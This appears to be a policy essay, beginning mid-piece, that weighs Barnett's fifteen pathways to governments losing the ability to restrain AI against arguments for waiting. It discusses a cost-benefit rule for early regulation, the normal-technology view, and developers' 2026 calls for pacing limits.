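Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The plan is far stricter than anything a legislature was close to passing in 2026. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may matter less to a government that would settle for legal liability or reports from companies.

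### Fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen ways to lose the option and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that governments cannot track or monitor | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Chip monitoring that fails |
| Training limits that stop working | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including more computing when a model runs | Training spread across many sites; research restrictions that fail | None |
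| Dangerous models already built | Development; release; release of models that can operate autonomously | None | None |
| Lost political feasibility | None | Society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Of the fifteen pathways, five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. The pathways also make one another more likely. One of them is someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, and eight of the other fourteen can directly cause that.

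Barnett uses that term broadly, to include a model that could not hurt anyone by itself but could automate enough AI research to produce a successor that could. Developers are already trying to automate their research, so they may meet this part of the definition first.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement and are not entirely consistent. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse in the table, but writes in the text that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Some of the irreversible changes also happen gradually. Researchers cannot unlearn a better algorithm, so every year of progress is irreversible, but most of those years will not have been the point of no return.

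Even for algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured, the timing is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the legal compute limit today would fit under that limit in about 25 months at the low end of this range, and in less than seven months at the high end.

### Why there may be no clear last moment

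Barnett gives three reasons why governments may not recognise the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's capabilities before training it, or how to measure whether a particular model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might discover a threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett recommends that they act early.

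Barnett concludes that no reliable indicators precede the point of no return. This is convincing if it means that no indicator can give the date, but indicators can still be useful, because a government can often tell that a risk is growing without knowing when it will become unmanageable. Barnett's own recommendations rely on this, since he wants governments to track chips and AI capabilities so that they know when to impose restraints.

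### What "reversible" means for the political signs

Overseers might watch for signs such as a bill weakened by lobbying or a case dropped by a regulator. These signs resemble two of the four pathways rated reversible, company influence and weak enforcement. If the ratings are right, the signs are poor evidence that the point of no return has passed. Voters can replace a legislature, and the new one can restore a penalty or hire more investigators.

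Barnett's rating for enforcement concerns whether countries would punish one another for breaking an agreement, in extreme cases with military force. He expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably follow through. That reasoning does not apply to a regulator with too few lawyers to sue a developer.

A reversible problem can also cause an irreversible one while it lasts. In Barnett's table, weak enforcement can make restrictions on research fail, and that failure is difficult to reverse. It can lead to further algorithmic progress and then to a dangerous model, both of which are almost impossible to reverse. If a government restored enforcement at that stage, the restrictions would no longer protect anyone.

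Barnett never lists company influence as a direct cause of another pathway, but he thinks it worsens society's dependence on AI and makes states' refusal of verification more damaging. He also thinks companies may use their own AI to turn public opinion against restraint. If this worked well, calling company influence "reversible" would be too hopeful, because the voters who had to undo it would themselves be influenced.

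The political signs are therefore most useful for deciding when to act. By the time overseers see evidence that someone has built and copied a dangerous model, they can do little except limit the damage. They should respond to a gutted bill or an abandoned investigation while it is still easy to reverse, without claiming that it proves much.

### The case for waiting

One good reason to wait is that legislators who act early have to write rules before they understand the problem. Even *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that agrees time is short, says the EU's AI Act and AI Office risk being premature. It warns that they could commit European institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops, and predicts that the act will be hard to amend. The EU has since amended the act, so it was less rigid than CFG feared.

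Limits on training compute can also become outdated quickly, because the algorithmic progress Barnett describes lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In the December disclosure that IT之家 reported, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold it had accepted when it supported California's SB 53.

Early rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who calls Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.15% of the $13 billion that OpenAI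 earned in 2025, but 40% of a start-up's $50 million revenue. Driving out small developers would also leave governments with fewer suppliers, which would make it harder to punish any of them.

Legislators can exempt small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a rule that requires the same audit for every model, but much weaker against one that covers only frontier developers. The narrower rule would, however, miss some dangerous models.

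Warnings can also lose credibility, because people who hear every year that disaster is near, and do not see one, may stop listening. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one episode a year in which safety fears have taken over the debate about AI, starting with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. These were not all false alarms, since one trigger in 2026 was an actual break-in at Hugging Face.

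Even a forecaster who estimated the risk correctly could lose credibility. If the window for acting has a 2% chance of closing each year, it has an 82% chance of still being open after ten years. Someone who gave an accurate warning every year would therefore probably reach the end of the decade with the window still open, and would look foolish to anyone who had forgotten the 18% chance that it would close.

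### How much time slow adoption gives

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known argument that society has time to adapt. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and they expect it to change society only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. If so, regulators can watch problems develop and write better rules than they could today.

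Their latest statements leave more room for early action than the slogan suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL in November. They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace, and they want to make resilience central to managing AI risks, with alignment as only one of many defences. But they also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research behind its successors, and want to test for it to get early warnings.

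The researchers' evidence so far suggests that AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology view holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, intervenes. In a later post, he argued that AI could take over every research task that people can specify and still leave a human bottleneck, because people would do the work between the tasks. He considers this bottleneck essential for staying in control. He thinks control could break at "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without people, and that this is a more important and more tractable target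 for regulation than compute thresholds.

So a leading sceptic of imminent superintelligence would regulate the same process that Barnett fears, although with different tools. They disagree mainly about how likely that process is and how soon it might start.

Slow adoption helps with some of Barnett's pathways more than others. Hospitals and ministries take years to rebuild their work around a new tool, which gives governments time to deal with society's dependence on AI. But slow adoption doesn't help with a dangerous model that a developer builds and uses in its own laboratory, since nobody else has to adopt it. Regulators are organizations too, so if organizations change slowly, oversight probably will as well.

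### What it costs to wait a year

A simple rule makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that the window closes unseen during the next year, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of having a measure in force for that year. Waiting costs *p* × *L* on average and saves *C*, so a government should act now if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the loss is 100 and the cost of acting is 3, in the same units. If the yearly chance is 10%, waiting a year saves 3 but adds an expected loss of 10, so the government should act. At 2%, the expected loss is only 2, less than the 3 saved, so it should wait. The break-even point is 3%.

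Nobody can say with any confidence which side of 3% the true figure is on. Barnett does not put a number on it. People also disagree about *L*, and the break-even chance moves a long way when they do:

| Loss if the window closes | Break-even chance for a hard limit (*C* = 3) | Break-even chance for a reporting duty (*C* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.005% |

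Someone who expects society to cope fairly well might choose the first row, and someone who fears a lasting catastrophe might choose the last. They would disagree about a hard limit if the yearly chance were anywhere between 0.3% and 15%, a range that includes many serious estimates, but about the reporting duty only if it were below 0.25%.

But the rule favors early action too much, because it assumes that governments would later want to use the option and that acting now would certainly preserve it. Perhaps they would want to use it in only half of cases, and a hard limit would keep the window open in 40% of those. A 10% chance of the window closing then counts as only 10% × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%, and the government should wait after all. The break-even chance for the hard limit rises from 3% to 15%.

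Reporting would do less to preserve the option to act. If it worked in only 10% of the cases where governments wanted that option, its break-even chance would rise to 1%. A government that put the yearly chance at 2% should therefore still require reports, but it should not impose the hard limit even if it put the chance at 10%. These inputs are invented, and reporting would fail if nobody read the reports. But reporting costs so much less than a hard limit that it can be worthwhile even if it is far less effective.

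After a year of reports, a government would also have a better estimate of *p* and could reconsider the hard limit.

### Making a mistake cheaper

*C* should include the risk of bad rules. A hard limit might cost 1 a year directly and have a 20% chance of being badly designed, and a bad design might cost another 10 before legislators repealed it. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 3. If the law expired after a year unless the legislature renewed it, a bad design might cost only 2.5, and the expected cost would fall to 1.5. With a loss of 100 and a 2% yearly chance, this reduction changes the answer under the simple rule from waiting to acting. The expiry date affects the decision as much as a large amount of new evidence would, although it also gives opponents a yearly chance to let a good law lapse.

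The rule also shows how much evidence overseers need. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that the window is about to close, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if it is as if it is not. The estimate rises to 3.9%, which is above the simple rule's break-even point for a hard limit. Evidence can therefore justify acting even when it is far too weak to establish that a gap is decisive. Once the estimate is well above break-even, waiting for more signs only delays a decision they are unlikely to change.

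The arithmetic stops being useful when someone makes *L* enormous. If the loss is a million, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify a measure that costs almost 1, and the same reasoning would justify dozens of measures that conflict with one another. Anyone who counts catastrophes in *L* also has to include in *C* any catastrophes the measure itself could cause. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and someone who shares that fear should include that risk in the cost of pausing.

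Barnett's recommendations differ in how burdensome they would be. At a minimum, he wants mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. These measures would impose little burden, and legislators could easily repeal them. Stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as at American nuclear plants, would be more burdensome but would still let development continue.

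He also advises governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting from the cloud. This advice is harder to assess, because it would keep chips in a few large sites that inspectors can find but would also send customers to the biggest cloud companies. A government that feared concentrated power would have to count that as a large part of *C*.

### When developers ask for rules

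On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for different things, though VandeHei and Allen describe both as begging for limits.

Anthropic wanted a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies with roughly the access of employees, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build later ones. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

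OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a pact between companies than a request for binding law, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards.

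The companies had been making such proposals for months. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the heads of all three published plans that agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed on Washington's role. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the three were exploring a self-regulatory organization. VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

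These requests can be read as evidence that overseers can still act. Amodei writes that legislation is the only way to make sure every company complies, and he would have little reason to ask for a law if he thought the government could not enforce it against his rivals.

A less comfortable reading is that restraint already depends on the companies' consent. Developers had chosen most of the limits on the pace of development at the time. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but it could drop either policy without asking anyone.

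These voluntary steps also achieve very little, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
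| 60–90 day wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

The estimates are highly uncertain, and the last one assumes the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, two months is a sixth of the time California needed to bring SB 53 into force. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and a deal with China, and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

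Sacks offers a third reading, that Anthropic wants rules because they would hurt its smaller competitors. Amodei had already mentioned this charge in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Some of his requests don't fit it well. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would probably also have asked for protection from lawsuits and stricter states.

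The requests are weak evidence for choosing between these readings, because a company would ask for rules under any of them. They do count against the excuse that a united industry was blocking any law. Since at least one leading developer is asking for legislation, the absence of new laws after eleven weeks looks more like a lack of will or time in Washington than a lack of power.

A better test would be whether Congress can impose a rule that the companies did not ask for. It could add one to the law that Anthropic wants, such as a right for government inspectors to read internal forecasts without the company's permission. If the rule passed and the companies obeyed it, their consent would matter less than it seems to. If legislators passed everything Anthropic wanted but dropped the one rule that every developer opposed, they would have learned that they could regulate the companies only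 about as far as the companies allowed.

The companies' willingness also affects when to act, because it lowers *C*. A government that regulates a cooperative industry needs fewer court cases and risks less disruption. That willingness may not last, since a developer that wants common rules while its rivals are close behind could lose interest once it is far ahead. If Congress had already given inspectors a legal right of entry, the developer would still have to let them in.
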